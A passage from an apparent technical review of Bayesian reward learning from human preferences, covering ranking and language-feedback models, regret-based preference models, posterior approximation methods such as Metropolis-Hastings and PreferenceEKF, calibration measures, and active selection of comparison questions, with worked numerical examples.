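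For rankings, *Improving through Interaction* uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the user picks the best trajectory, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The chance of picking a trajectory is its strength divided by the total strength of the trajectories still available, and the probability of the ranking is the product of these chances. With only two trajectories, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

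Suppose the user also sees a third route, midway between A and B on both features, and ranks B first, the middle route second and A last. A clearance-only user would pick B first with probability 0.67 and then the middle route over A with probability 0.73, so the full ranking has probability 0.49. The same ranking has probability 0.22 for the balanced user and 0.02 for the speed-only user. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the clearance-only user is 0.66, compared with 0.55 after the single comparison.

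The formula works poorly when several trajectories are nearly identical. If a user likes the direct route and the detour equally, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. Adding a second detour that differs from the first by a centimetre gives each of the three a one-third chance, so the direct route's chance falls even though the user has no real new option. A designer can reduce this problem by showing trajectories that differ clearly from one another.

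### Comparative language

A comparison shows which trajectory the user prefers but not why. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), the user instead watches one trajectory and says how to improve it. A user who sees the arm pass over a hot pan might say "move farther from the stove".

The program first has to learn what such sentences mean as changes in motion. The researchers collected pairs of trajectories with sentences describing how the second differed from the first, whether or not anyone would want that difference. They trained one network to turn a trajectory into a vector, φ, and fine-tuned a pretrained language model to turn a sentence into a vector of the same length, ψ. Training made ψ point in the same direction as the change in φ from the first trajectory to the second. In two simulated environments,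 the direction was right for 85% and 83% of the test examples.

When the user comments on a trajectory, the program adds ψ to φ. The result represents an imagined trajectory with the requested improvement, although the robot never has to perform it. The program then treats the sentence as a choice of the imagined trajectory over the real one and applies the Bradley-Terry model. With a linear reward, the original trajectory would cancel out, leaving

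P(improved over original) = σ(β w·ψ)

The user also chose to mention the stove rather than something else. Yang and colleagues infer from this that moving away from the stove would probably help more than any other change. They therefore add a second set of comparisons, between the requested improvement and improvements the user didn't request. In simulation, using both sets worked better than using either alone.

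Ten people tried the method with a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. They gave 20 comments in one session and answered 20 comparisons in the other. After every five questions, they rated the trajectory that scored highest under the learned reward. Ratings over the whole session were significantly higher with language, and each comment took 11.3% less time than a comparison, including typing. Nine people found language time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for language. Both methods used randomly selected trajectories, so the study doesn't show whether language would beat well-chosen comparisons.

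Yang and colleagues train a single reward network to make the user's comments as probable as possible. A Bayesian version would keep many possible rewards and reweight them after each comment. After several comments about the stove, the likely rewards could still differ on speed, so the robot could ask about that next. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to choose its questions actively.

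A Bayesian version would also need to avoid counting one sentence twice. Suppose each of the three candidate users can say "keep more clearance", "go faster" or "leave it as it is", and that each of the first two requests raises the relevant feature by 1. If the program treats a request for more clearance as two preferences, one over the original route and one over a faster route, the clearance-only user's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.51. If it treats the request as one choice from three options, using the first step of the Plackett-Luce model, the probability rises from 0.33 to 0.47. The second calculation is more defensible because the user made only one choice.

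*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian update to combine language with physical corrections. For example, a driver might nudge the steering wheel and say "Stay far from the cones!" A language model estimates which weights the sentence concerns, how far each should shift, and how clearly the sentence implies that shift. The program treats the suggested shift as a measurement with normally distributed error, and assigns a larger variance to vaguer sentences.

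For example, suppose the current weight on distance from the cones is 0.2 with a variance of 0.25, and a sentence suggests raising it by 0.6. If the suggestion has the same variance, Bayes' rule moves the weight halfway, to 0.5. If the sentence is a vague "Stay away!" and the suggestion has a variance of 0.75, the weight moves only to 0.35. The full method also includes the evidence from the steering correction. Abi Nader and colleagues report that the full method reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with using physical corrections alone or simpler ways of combining them with language. The update still depends on the language model's estimates, so if the model misreads the sentence and gives its estimate a low variance, the result would be a wrong estimate of the user's preferences with too little uncertainty.

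Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) also combine language with trajectory rankings in their MAPLE system, which uses a language model to represent a distribution over preference functions.

### Whether people judge total reward or regret

Many systems ask people to compare short clips instead of complete trajectories. Researchers usually assume that people compare the clips by partial return, the total reward collected during each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge regret, or how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best available behaviour.

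To calculate regret, let V be the most reward the robot could still collect from a given situation. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V(start of clip) − (reward during clip + V(end of clip))

P(A over B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

Suppose two clips of the coffee arm begin in the same position, where V, the best possible future reward, is 10. In clip A, the arm moves quickly towards the laptop, and the clip stops just before a collision. The arm collects a reward of 2, but V falls to 3, so the regret is 5. In clip B, the arm slows down and steers away. It collects a reward of 1 and V ends at 9, so the regret is 0. Someone judging by partial return would choose A 73% of the time, while someone judging by regret would choose B more than 99% of the time.

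The two models agree when both trajectories start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events, because the starting values then cancel and no future reward remains. The choice between them therefore matters little for complete runs of the mug task but a great deal for two-second clips.

Knox and colleagues tested the models with a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost a small amount for each move. Participants learned these rules and practised driving before comparing short paths. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. They measured each model's average prediction error with log loss, where lower is better. Guessing at random scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57.

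The regret model was better, but neither model predicted people's answers well. These losses mean that the regret model gave the actual answers a typical probability of about 0.57 and the other model about 0.54, where guessing gives 0.50. The choice of model had more effect on the learned behaviour than on prediction. With small sets of answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. With large sets, both models always produced near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better.

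Knox and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the regret model. Suppose the van loses 1 point at each step, but the program mistakenly learns that it gains 1 point. The partial returns of two clips of equal length would rise by the same amount, so the comparison between them would not change. But the van would do best by avoiding its destination and driving forever. The regret model predicts different answers under the two rewards, and the researchers prove that unlimited comparisons would identify the correct set of optimal policies.

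The main objections to regret are practical. The user has to recognise good behaviour, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task. The program also has to work out the best possible behaviour for each reward it considers, which takes a lot of computation when a Bayesian method tracks thousands of rewards. Knox and colleagues used an approximation to avoid solving the task again at every step.

Other models fall between the two. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy assume a person judges a clip by the reward in it plus the future reward they expect. A user who trusts the arm to brake may therefore judge the same clip differently from one who expects a crash. Marklund and Van Roy show that a program can infer the person's goals whatever those expectations are. *SP3O* (2026) assumes people understand how the robot's current policy behaves, which requires less knowledge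 than recognising the best possible behaviour.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether designers can change how people judge clips. When the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, people's answers moved towards the displayed measure. Each group had about 40 people. A real robot couldn't display these numbers because it wouldn't know the user's reward.

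The researchers then trained people to use one measure or the other, ten in each group. Both kinds of training worked on the task people had practised. On a new task, only the training in partial return still had an effect, possibly because calculating regret tired people out. Even so, regret fitted untrained people's answers better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained to use it. This supports the original finding, although several of the same researchers ran both studies and both used grid worlds.

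Changing the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making moved them slightly, but not significantly, towards regret. These groups had only nine people each.

Answers that matched a model more closely didn't always lead to better behaviour. People trained to judge partial return followed that model closely on the task they had practised, yet the program learned worse rewards from their answers than from untrained people's. The researchers blame the information that partial return leaves out, as with the van that avoids its destination.

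Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave tests with robots to future work. Until someone runs them, complete trajectories from the same starting point are safer for a robot arm, because the two models then make the same predictions. If a task is too long for that, the designer can at least avoid ending clips just before an important consequence and ask every user the question in the same words.

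## Computing the belief when it has no simple formula

When the weights can take any value in a continuous range, Bayes' rule divides by an integral, written here as Z:

P(w | answers) = P(w) × σ(β w·d₁) × σ(β w·d₂) × … / Z

Here d₁ is the feature list of the trajectory the user chose in the first comparison minus the feature list of the one they rejected. Z is the total of the numerator over all allowed lists of weights. The program can quickly compute the numerator for any one list of weights, but no general formula gives Z.

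Some combinations of prior and likelihood give a belief with a simple formula. When the driver said "Stay far from the cones!", the belief and the measurement error both followed bell curves. Their product is another bell curve, so the program only had to compute a new mean and variance. Multiplying a bell curve by a logistic curve gives a lopsided shape with no standard formula, and each further answer multiplies the belief by another logistic curve.

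The program could instead add up the numerator over a grid. With 100 values per weight, a grid over two weights has 10,000 points, and one over four has 100 million. Even a small neural network has thousands of parameters, too many for a grid. Programs therefore either draw samples from the posterior without computing Z, or approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution.

### Sampling linear weights with Metropolis-Hastings

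Metropolis-Hastings builds a long list of weight vectors in which each region appears about as often as its posterior probability requires:

1. Start from any allowed weights.
2. Propose new weights by adding a small random amount to each current one.
3. Divide the numerator for the proposal by the numerator for the current weights.
4. If this ratio is 1 or more, move to the proposal. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
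5. Record the weights, whether or not they changed, and return to step 2.

Z is the same for both sets of weights, so it cancels in step 3. The simple ratio is correct when a jump from one point to another is as likely as the reverse jump. For other proposals, the full method includes a correction.

In the earlier example, the user chose B over A and then C over D, so d₁ = (−2, 2) and d₂ = (3, −1). The table shows four steps with β = 1, a uniform prior over the unit ball and made-up proposals.

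| Current weights | Proposal | Ratio | Random number from 0 to 1 | Weights recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.42 | Not needed | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.96 | 0.35 | (0.4, 0.9) |
| (0.4, 0.9) | (−0.2, 0.9) | 0.39 | 0.72 | (0.4, 0.9) |
| (0.4, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.8) | 0 | Not needed | (0.4, 0.9) |

The last proposal lies outside the unit ball, where the prior is zero. The repeated entries give probable weights a larger share of the list. After many steps, the average of the list approximates the posterior mean of the weights. The share of entries with a larger clearance weight than speed weight approximates the probability that the user cares more about clearance than speed.

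The early entries depend on the starting point, so programs discard them as "burn-in". Neighbouring entries are also very similar, so many programs keep only one in every few. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) took 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th after that, leaving 9,750 samples. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) starts each new round from the previous round's estimate, which should already be in a probable region.

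Small steps explore the weights slowly, and large ones are usually rejected because they land on improbable weights. Adaptive Metropolis therefore adjusts its proposals to the spread of the samples so far. It has been a common choice for linear rewards, from *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025).

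Sampling is easier when the reward is linear. With the Bradley-Terry model and a uniform prior over the unit ball, the posterior then has only one peak, so the sampler can't get stuck on a minor one. The main drawback is that the sampler has to run again after each answer. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) reduces this computation by replacing the likelihood with a simpler function and choosing several comparisons at a time.

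### Fitting a bell curve to a Gaussian process posterior

Sampling is slow for a Gaussian process, which can have 400 unknown rewards after 200 comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues instead used the Laplace approximation, which has three steps:

1. Find the peak of the posterior, the most probable set of rewards.
2. Measure how sharply the logarithm of the posterior curves downwards there.
3. Use a bell curve with the same peak and curvature in place of the posterior.

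The approximation is P(θ | answers) ≈ N(θ_peak, H⁻¹), where θ is the list of unknowns and N is a bell curve with mean θ_peak and covariance H⁻¹. The posterior is highest at θ_peak, and H is the table of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at that point. The normalizing constant Z doesn't affect the position of the peak or the curvature, so the program never has to compute it.

An example with one unknown shows the calculation. Let a be the detour's reward advantage over the direct route, with a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1. The user chooses the detour in five independent answers, and β is 1. The log posterior is then −a²/2 + 5 log σ(a), plus a constant. Its slope is zero at a = 1.18, where the curvature is 1.90, so the approximate posterior variance is 1/1.90, or 0.53.

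This gives a mean of 1.18 and a standard deviation of 0.73. The exact posterior, which a computer can work out for a single unknown, has a mean of 1.24 and a standard deviation of 0.74. The exact probability that the user prefers the direct route is 4.2%, and the approximation gives 5.2%. These small errors arise because the exact posterior is skewed. The approximation describes only one peak, so it would be much worse for a posterior with several.

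Cercola and colleagues point out that computation time grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, so twice as many comparisons take about eight times as long. In their tests, a Gaussian process with the Laplace approximation processed about 850 comparisons in ten hours on a problem with two inputs, and ran out of memory after 650 on a problem with ten. These limits matter little when a person answers 50 questions about a robot arm.

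### Ensembles and dropout

The posterior of a neural network usually has many peaks. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, for example, changes the list of parameters without changing any prediction. An ensemble can reach several peaks because each network starts from different random parameters. Zhou and Biyik compare their own method with an ensemble of five networks trained this way, each of which also receives the answers in a different order.

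The program averages the five predictions to get the probability of an answer, but the average alone can be ambiguous. If all five give the detour a 50% chance, the user probably finds the routes about equal. If some give it 95% and others 5%, the average may still be 50%, but the program hasn't learned what this user prefers.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses an ensemble of ten networks to measure uncertainty while collecting answers, then fits a single linear model to all the answers as the final reward.

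Dropout needs only one network, because each random pattern of switched-off parts acts as a separate sample. Brown and colleagues used 50 random patterns, each of which switched off about half of the last layer. They note, citing earlier work by Osband, that the spread of the samples doesn't shrink to zero as answers accumulate. A posterior should narrow with more evidence, but dropout keeps switching off about half of the layer however many questions the user has answered.

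### Sampling only the last layer

The last layer of a reward network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. If the designer freezes the earlier layers, the reward is linear in the learned features, and Metropolis-Hastings works again. Brown and colleagues used this idea in Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which learned to play Atari games from 12 ranked recordings of mediocre play.

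A network first learned to turn the game images into 64 features. Training it only on the rankings could have produced features that fit those 12 recordings and little else, so it also learned to reconstruct images, predict what came next, identify the player's action and estimate the time between two images.

They then froze the features and added them up over each recording. Since the sums never change, the program can test a proposed reward by multiplying 64 weights by 12 stored sums. It drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. An older approach, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, would have needed more than ten hours per sample because it has to relearn the game for every proposed reward.

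Policies trained on the resulting rewards beat the best recording in all five games, and in three of them also beat an earlier method that learned only a point estimate.

The samples can also give a lower bound on how good a policy is. The program runs the policy 100 times, averages its feature totals, and multiplies the averages by each sampled weight vector to get a list of plausible values for the policy. The bound is the value that 5% of the list falls below. If the posterior is accurate, there is a 95% chance that the policy is at least that good.

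Brown and colleagues tested the bounds on policies of different quality, including one that did nothing. In some games, doing nothing keeps the player alive for a very long time, so a learned reward that slightly favours survival can give this policy a high total reward.

| Game and policy | Actual score | Predicted average | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, trained on the real score | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
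| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, trained on the real score | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest, trained on the real score | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

The policies in the table that learned from the real score were only partly trained. In Beam Rider, the average favoured the useless policy, but the bound rated it poorly. In Breakout, the bound gave the best policy the worst rating. The recordings never scored above 32, so they contained little evidence about play as good as that policy's. In Seaquest, the bound failed completely.

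More rankings fixed both failures. In Breakout, adding one recording of the best policy and one of a policy that does nothing raised the best policy's bound to 289.1 and lowered the do-nothing policy's bound to −13.5. In Seaquest, adding a single recording of the do-nothing policy lowered its bound to −578.2.

Another test showed an error that is harder to notice. In the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, a policy trained on the learned reward scored 649, while one trained on the real score reached 2,135. Yet the bound was higher for the weaker policy, at 38.1 against 19.5. A designer therefore shouldn't rely much on the 95% figure when the policy was trained on the same learned reward used to compute the bound.

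Brown and colleagues also computed bounds with an ensemble of five networks and with dropout. The ensemble rated a policy that does nothing below all four partly trained policies in every game, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed. But in Beam Rider it rated the best of those four policies below the worst. With dropout, the policy that does nothing got by far the highest bound in Breakout and Seaquest. None of the three methods was reliable in every game. The rankings came from the game's score, so these tests don't show how well the methods work with human answers.

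### A bell curve over the last layer

Cercola and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to the last layer instead of sampling it. They train the reward model in the usual way, then compute the curvature matrix H at the best-fitting parameters. In their language-model test, the last layer has about 512 parameters, so H has about 260,000 entries and they can compute it exactly. The same matrix for all of a language model's parameters would be far too large to store.

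Training adjusted about six million parameters in this test, so the approximation treats almost all of them as certain. It captures uncertainty about how to weight the learned features, but not about whether they are the right features.

The method's clearest advantage was over the Gaussian process on a standard mathematical test function. With two inputs, its final error was 44% lower on average. With ten inputs, it completed all 4,000 comparisons, while the Gaussian process ran out of memory.

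The researchers compared the method with ordinary RLHF on the small language model, using another AI model in place of human annotators. After 1,400 preference comparisons, the best version predicted 59.7% of the test answers correctly, against 56.1% for ordinary RLHF. After 3,500, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. The paper describes the second gain as 14%, but the difference is 8.6 percentage points, or a relative gain of about 16%. The second result came from a single run.

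The Bayesian version used a selection rule to pick comparisons, while ordinary RLHF used random ones, so the gain came from the approximation and the selection rule together. The researchers describe the uncertainty estimates as calibrated but report only accuracy, and they didn't test policies trained with the reward models.

### PreferenceEKF: tracking a small part of the network

The reward networks in most of Zhou and Biyik's experiments have two hidden layers of 64 units, or roughly 5,000 parameters. A bell curve over all of them would need a covariance table with about 25 million entries. Their method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a belief about only 200 numbers, z, whose table has 40,000 entries. An affine map, which is a multiplication followed by an addition, turns these numbers into the network's full list of parameters, θ:

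θ = A z + θ*

θ* is one complete setting of the network's parameters. Each of the 200 columns of A is a direction that can change every parameter, and z sets how far to move in each direction. Suppose a network has three parameters, θ* = (1, 2, 0), and A has a single column, (0.5, −1, 2). Setting z to 0.2 then gives the parameters (1.1, 1.8, 0.4). This map can adjust every layer of the network, whereas last-layer methods adjust only the last one.

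To build the map, the program trains the network on eight answered comparisons for 420 steps. It skips the first 20 steps, then saves the parameters at every other step, which gives 200 snapshots. A singular value decomposition, a calculation closely related to principal component analysis, finds the main directions in which the snapshots differ. These directions become the columns of A, the last snapshot becomes θ*, and both stay fixed afterwards. Random directions, which need no initial answers, worked as well or better when there were enough of them.

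The belief about z starts as a bell curve centred on zero. The program updates it with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track things like a vehicle's position from noisy sensor readings. Here z takes the place of the position, and each answer takes the place of a reading. With only one number in z, the update after each answer is:

1. Add a little to the belief's variance, Σ, to allow for drift in the parameters.
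2. Compute p, the probability of choosing trajectory A at the current mean.
3. Compute H, the rate at which p changes with z.
4. Compute the gain, K = ΣH / (H²Σ + V), where V is the assumed variance of the error in an answer.
5. Add K × (y − p) to the mean, where y is 1 if the user chose A and 0 if they chose B, and subtract KHΣ from the variance.

With 200 numbers, the same steps use vectors and matrices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, H is p(1 − p) times the rate at which the reward difference changes with z.

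Suppose the program predicts that A and B are equally good, so p = 0.5, and the reward difference changes by 4 for each unit of z. Then H is 1. Zhou and Biyik set both the starting variance and V to 0.07, so K is 0.5 if we ignore the drift. If the user chooses A, the mean rises from 0 to 0.25 and the variance falls from 0.07 to 0.035. The predicted chance of choosing A rises from 50% to 73%. The program can then discard the answer, because the new belief contains everything the program will use from it.

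The filter treats the curve of p as a straight line near the current mean. The program reduces the resulting error by recalculating the line around the updated mean several times, which in this example lowers the new mean to about 0.23.

### What the Gaussian assumptions change

PreferenceEKF assumes the belief about z is a single bell curve. It also treats an answer as the predicted probability plus an error drawn from a bell curve of fixed width, although an answer can only be 0 or 1.

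These assumptions can change the result considerably. In the example, the exact posterior mean would be about 0.11, so the filter moves the belief about twice as far as it should. Suppose instead that the program had given A a 99% chance and the user chose B. Exact Bayesian updating would shift the mean by about −0.27, but the filter shifts it by only about −0.05. With these settings, the filter updates too much on answers that were hard to predict and too little on surprising ones. The small update after a surprising answer limits the effect of a user's careless slip, but it also slows correction when the program is confident and wrong.

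The designer can adjust the balance by changing the variances. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all of them. When the starting variance was large and V was small, predictions improved for a few questions and then steadily got worse.

### Speed and accuracy

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots. The tasks included running, twirling a pen with a robot hand and moving through mazes. After the eight initial answers, a simulated user compared 60 pairs of 50-step clips and got roughly 5–15% of them wrong. The researchers repeated each task 12 times and compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and last-layer sampling.

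PreferenceEKF predicted answers significantly better than the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation over the course of training. Its small advantage over last-layer sampling wasn't significant. PreferenceEKF was about five times faster than the ensemble and over 40 times faster than last-layer sampling. When the methods chose their own comparisons, it took about 12 minutes and last-layer sampling took about 780.

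Much of this speed comes from using each answer once, while the other methods retrained on all the answers after every question. When the researchers gave every method a similar amount of computation per update, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn. Last-layer sampling still predicted well but remained slower.

Another test used recordings of real robot arms doing three tasks, such as putting a block in a bowl. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling again did best. The "preferences" in this test only favoured successful attempts over failed ones, so the test didn't compare different ways of doing a task well.

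### Measuring calibration

A method can pick the right answer most of the time and still be far too confident. Expected calibration error measures this by sorting predictions into bins by their stated probability. It takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of predictions that were correct, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

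Suppose a program makes 60 predictions with 70% confidence and gets 36 right, or 60%. It makes another 40 with 90% confidence and gets 36 right, or 90%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. The same 100 predictions have a Brier score of 0.186. Lower is better for both the Brier score and calibration error, but they measure different things. A program that always gives a probability of 50% would have no calibration error if it were right half the time, even though its predictions would be useless. Its Brier score would be 0.25, which is worse than the 0.186 in the example.

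Across three runs on one walking task, PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error of the five methods and the second-lowest Brier score, behind an ensemble that chose its own comparisons. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling also did best in diagrams covering all the tasks. However, the simulated users followed the same Bradley-Terry model that the methods assumed, so good calibration here doesn't guarantee good calibration with people.

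### Policies and human answers

Better reward predictions didn't produce better behaviour. Policies trained from the recorded data with each method's rewards performed about equally well, and they were as good as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. A reward model may only need to rank the main alternatives correctly to produce a good policy, in which case more accurate probabilities add little.

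The researchers also tried crowd-sourced answers from real people, which no method predicted well. They suggest that the annotators wanted different things, which a single bell curve can't represent. But the ensemble and dropout don't assume a bell curve, and they also predicted poorly. The annotators may also have judged the clips by something other than total reward, as the people in Knox and colleagues' study seemed to do. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

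### Which method suits which model

For a linear reward with a few weights, Metropolis-Hastings is the safest choice because it doesn't assume any shape for the posterior. The Laplace approximation suits a Gaussian process with up to a few hundred comparisons.

For a neural network with good features, a designer can sample the last layer, or fit a bell curve to it if sampling takes too long. PreferenceEKF is better when one person is answering questions and the robot has to update quickly after each answer, provided the designer can tune the variances first. An ensemble is reasonable if the designer has enough computing power to train several networks, and it had the best Brier score in Zhou and Biyik's test. Dropout is the easiest to add to an existing network, but it has the weakest evidence.

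## Choosing which comparison to ask next

A program can build thousands of pairs of trajectories for the user to compare, but most would provide very little information about the user's preferences. Before each question, the program therefore scores many candidate pairs and shows the user the highest-scoring one.

Ideally, the program would plan the whole series of questions at once. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, note that this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Practical systems are instead greedy, which means they pick the best single question for the current belief, update the belief with the answer, and repeat.

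### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues score a question by how much of the belief its answer should remove. The belief starts with a total probability of 1. When an answer arrives, the program multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the likelihood of that answer under those weights, which lowers the total. Bayes' rule would then rescale the total to 1, but the program skips this step when computing the score and counts the drop in the total as removed volume.

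If P(A) is the chance of answer A, averaged over the belief, then answer A leaves a total of P(A) and removes 1 − P(A). Averaging over both answers gives

volume removal = P(A) × (1 − P(A)) + P(B) × (1 − P(B))

In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the program builds each question from scratch by continuous optimisation, gradually adjusting the trajectories to raise the score. Every trajectory must obey the car's physics, and other vehicles can be on the road. In a driving simulation, this method reached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions and methods that didn't construct their own trajectories. Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on the number of questions the method needs, then tested the method with people.

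The score has a serious flaw, however. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the two answers are equally likely. This happens when half of the plausible users would firmly choose A and half would firmly choose B, which makes an excellent question, but it also happens when the two trajectories are identical. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question can score higher than one that shows the same trajectory twice. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the optimiser usually gets stuck on some other, more useful pair.

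Even when the trajectories differ, the difference can be too small to see. Suppose a user's preferred speed for a robot picking up plates could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. The question that best halves this range is whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

### Information gain

Information gain avoids this flaw by asking how predictable the answer would be if the program already knew the user's weights. It measures unpredictability with entropy. For an answer with probability p,

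H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one has a 90% chance, and 0 when one is certain. The score is

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer, given w)

The first term is high when the program can't predict what the user will choose. The second is low when the user can choose with confidence, whatever their weights are. If the two trajectories are identical, both terms equal 1 bit, so the information gain is 0, the lowest possible value. The information gain equals the expected fall in the entropy of the weights, but the entropy of a two-way answer is much easier to compute.

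The program estimates the score from M sets of weights drawn from the belief, for example by Metropolis-Hastings:

information gain ≈ (1/M) × sum over w and answers q of P(q | w) × log₂ (P(q | w) / average P(q))

Here the average of P(q) runs over all M samples. This takes about as much computation as volume removal and works with any belief that the program can sample from, including PreferenceEKF's bell curve.

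The three candidate users from the worked example illustrate how much the two scores can differ. The speed-only, balanced and clearance-only users each have a prior probability of 1/3, and β is 1. The first question compares two routes with a feature difference of (2, −2), the second compares two routes with a difference of (0.2, −0.2), and the third shows the same route twice.

| Feature difference | Volume removal | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the user is known | Information gain |
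|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 0.498 | 0.997 | 0.675 | 0.322 |
| (0.2, −0.2) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

A program that maximised volume removal would choose the second question over the first, although the first provides about 66 times as much information. If the program scored each question by the smaller of the volumes that its two answers remove, the first two questions would score 0.467 and 0.497, so it would still rank the second higher.

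The best question also changes as the belief changes. In the worked example, the second comparison has a feature difference of (3, −1). Before any answers, its information gain is 0.28 bits, less than the 0.32 bits for (2, −2). After the user chooses B in the first comparison, the gain is 0.20 bits for (3, −1) and 0.16 bits for another comparison with a difference of (2, −2). The program now mainly has to distinguish the balanced user from the clearance-only one, and (3, −1) does that better because those two users would tend to give opposite answers.

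Bıyık and colleagues show that choosing questions greedily loses only a limited amount of information. If the program picks from a finite list of questions and computes the scores exactly, a greedy series about three times as long as the best possible series is guaranteed to gather at least 95% as much information. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the gap may be much smaller in practice.

The score depends on the model of the user's mistakes. If the designer sets β ten times too high, the program will give the question (0.2, −0.2) a score of 0.32 bits. It will then show the user pairs they can hardly tell apart and treat the answers as strong evidence. Bıyık and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation and suggest learning the model for each person.

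### Tests with simulated and real users

The 2019 paper compares the two scores on four simulated tasks, including driving, throwing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a Fetch arm. The program picked each question from 500,000 random pairs, and 100 simulated users with random weights answered. The program learned the weights faster with information gain on all four tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than with random questions.

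Adding an "about equal" option improved both methods. It helped volume removal in particular, because a pair of identical trajectories no longer gets the highest score. Information gain still learned faster. The "about equal" answers were informative in themselves, beyond sparing users some forced guesses, since discarding them made learning worse on three of the four tasks.

Fifteen people then trained the simulated car and the throwing robot, and 12 trained a real Fetch arm. They first ranked the features by importance, which the researchers hoped would keep their answers consistent. Each person then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question. After every question, they rated how easy it was to choose and said whether they could see any difference between the two trajectories.

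People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart, significantly more than information gain did in the two simulations. Participants also compared the best trajectory according to each learned reward, and they significantly preferred the one from information gain for both the car and the throwing robot. The researchers skipped this comparison for the Fetch arm, the only real robot, because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long, so the evidence that information gain leads to better behaviour comes from simulation.

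### Why users may see no progress

A question can be informative and easy to answer but still show the user two bad trajectories. *Improving through Interaction* argues that choosing questions by information gain tends to produce such questions once the program has nearly learned the user's preferences.

Suppose the features of all possible trajectories fill a disc of radius 1, and the program has correctly concluded that the user's weights are (0.6, 0.8). The best trajectory has the features (0.6, 0.8) and a reward of 1. The program looks for two trajectories that have equal rewards under these weights, so that the answer is hard to predict, and that are as far apart as possible, so that a user with slightly different weights would find the choice easy. It picks (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are at opposite edges of the disc and both have a reward of 0. To the user, the robot seems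 to have learned nothing from their many earlier answers.

A question can be informative and still show better trajectories than these. The trajectories (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1) each have a reward of 0.8 and are 60% as far apart as the previous pair. But information gain does not increase when the behaviour shown is better, so maximising it favours the pair that is farther apart.

The proposed alternative starts from CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an established search method that needs only rankings. CMA-ES keeps a bell curve over features and draws a few candidates from it. After the user ranks them, it moves the centre towards the preferred ones and stretches the curve in directions that have led to improvement, so the behaviour improves over the session. However, many candidates fall close to the centre, so people struggle to tell them apart and make mistakes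 in the ranking.

CMA-ES-IG adds a step that spreads the candidates out:

1. Draw a large number of candidates from the CMA-ES bell curve.
2. Sort them into as many groups as there are trajectories to show, using k-means clustering, which puts similar candidates together.
3. Show the user the trajectory at the centre of each group and ask for a ranking.
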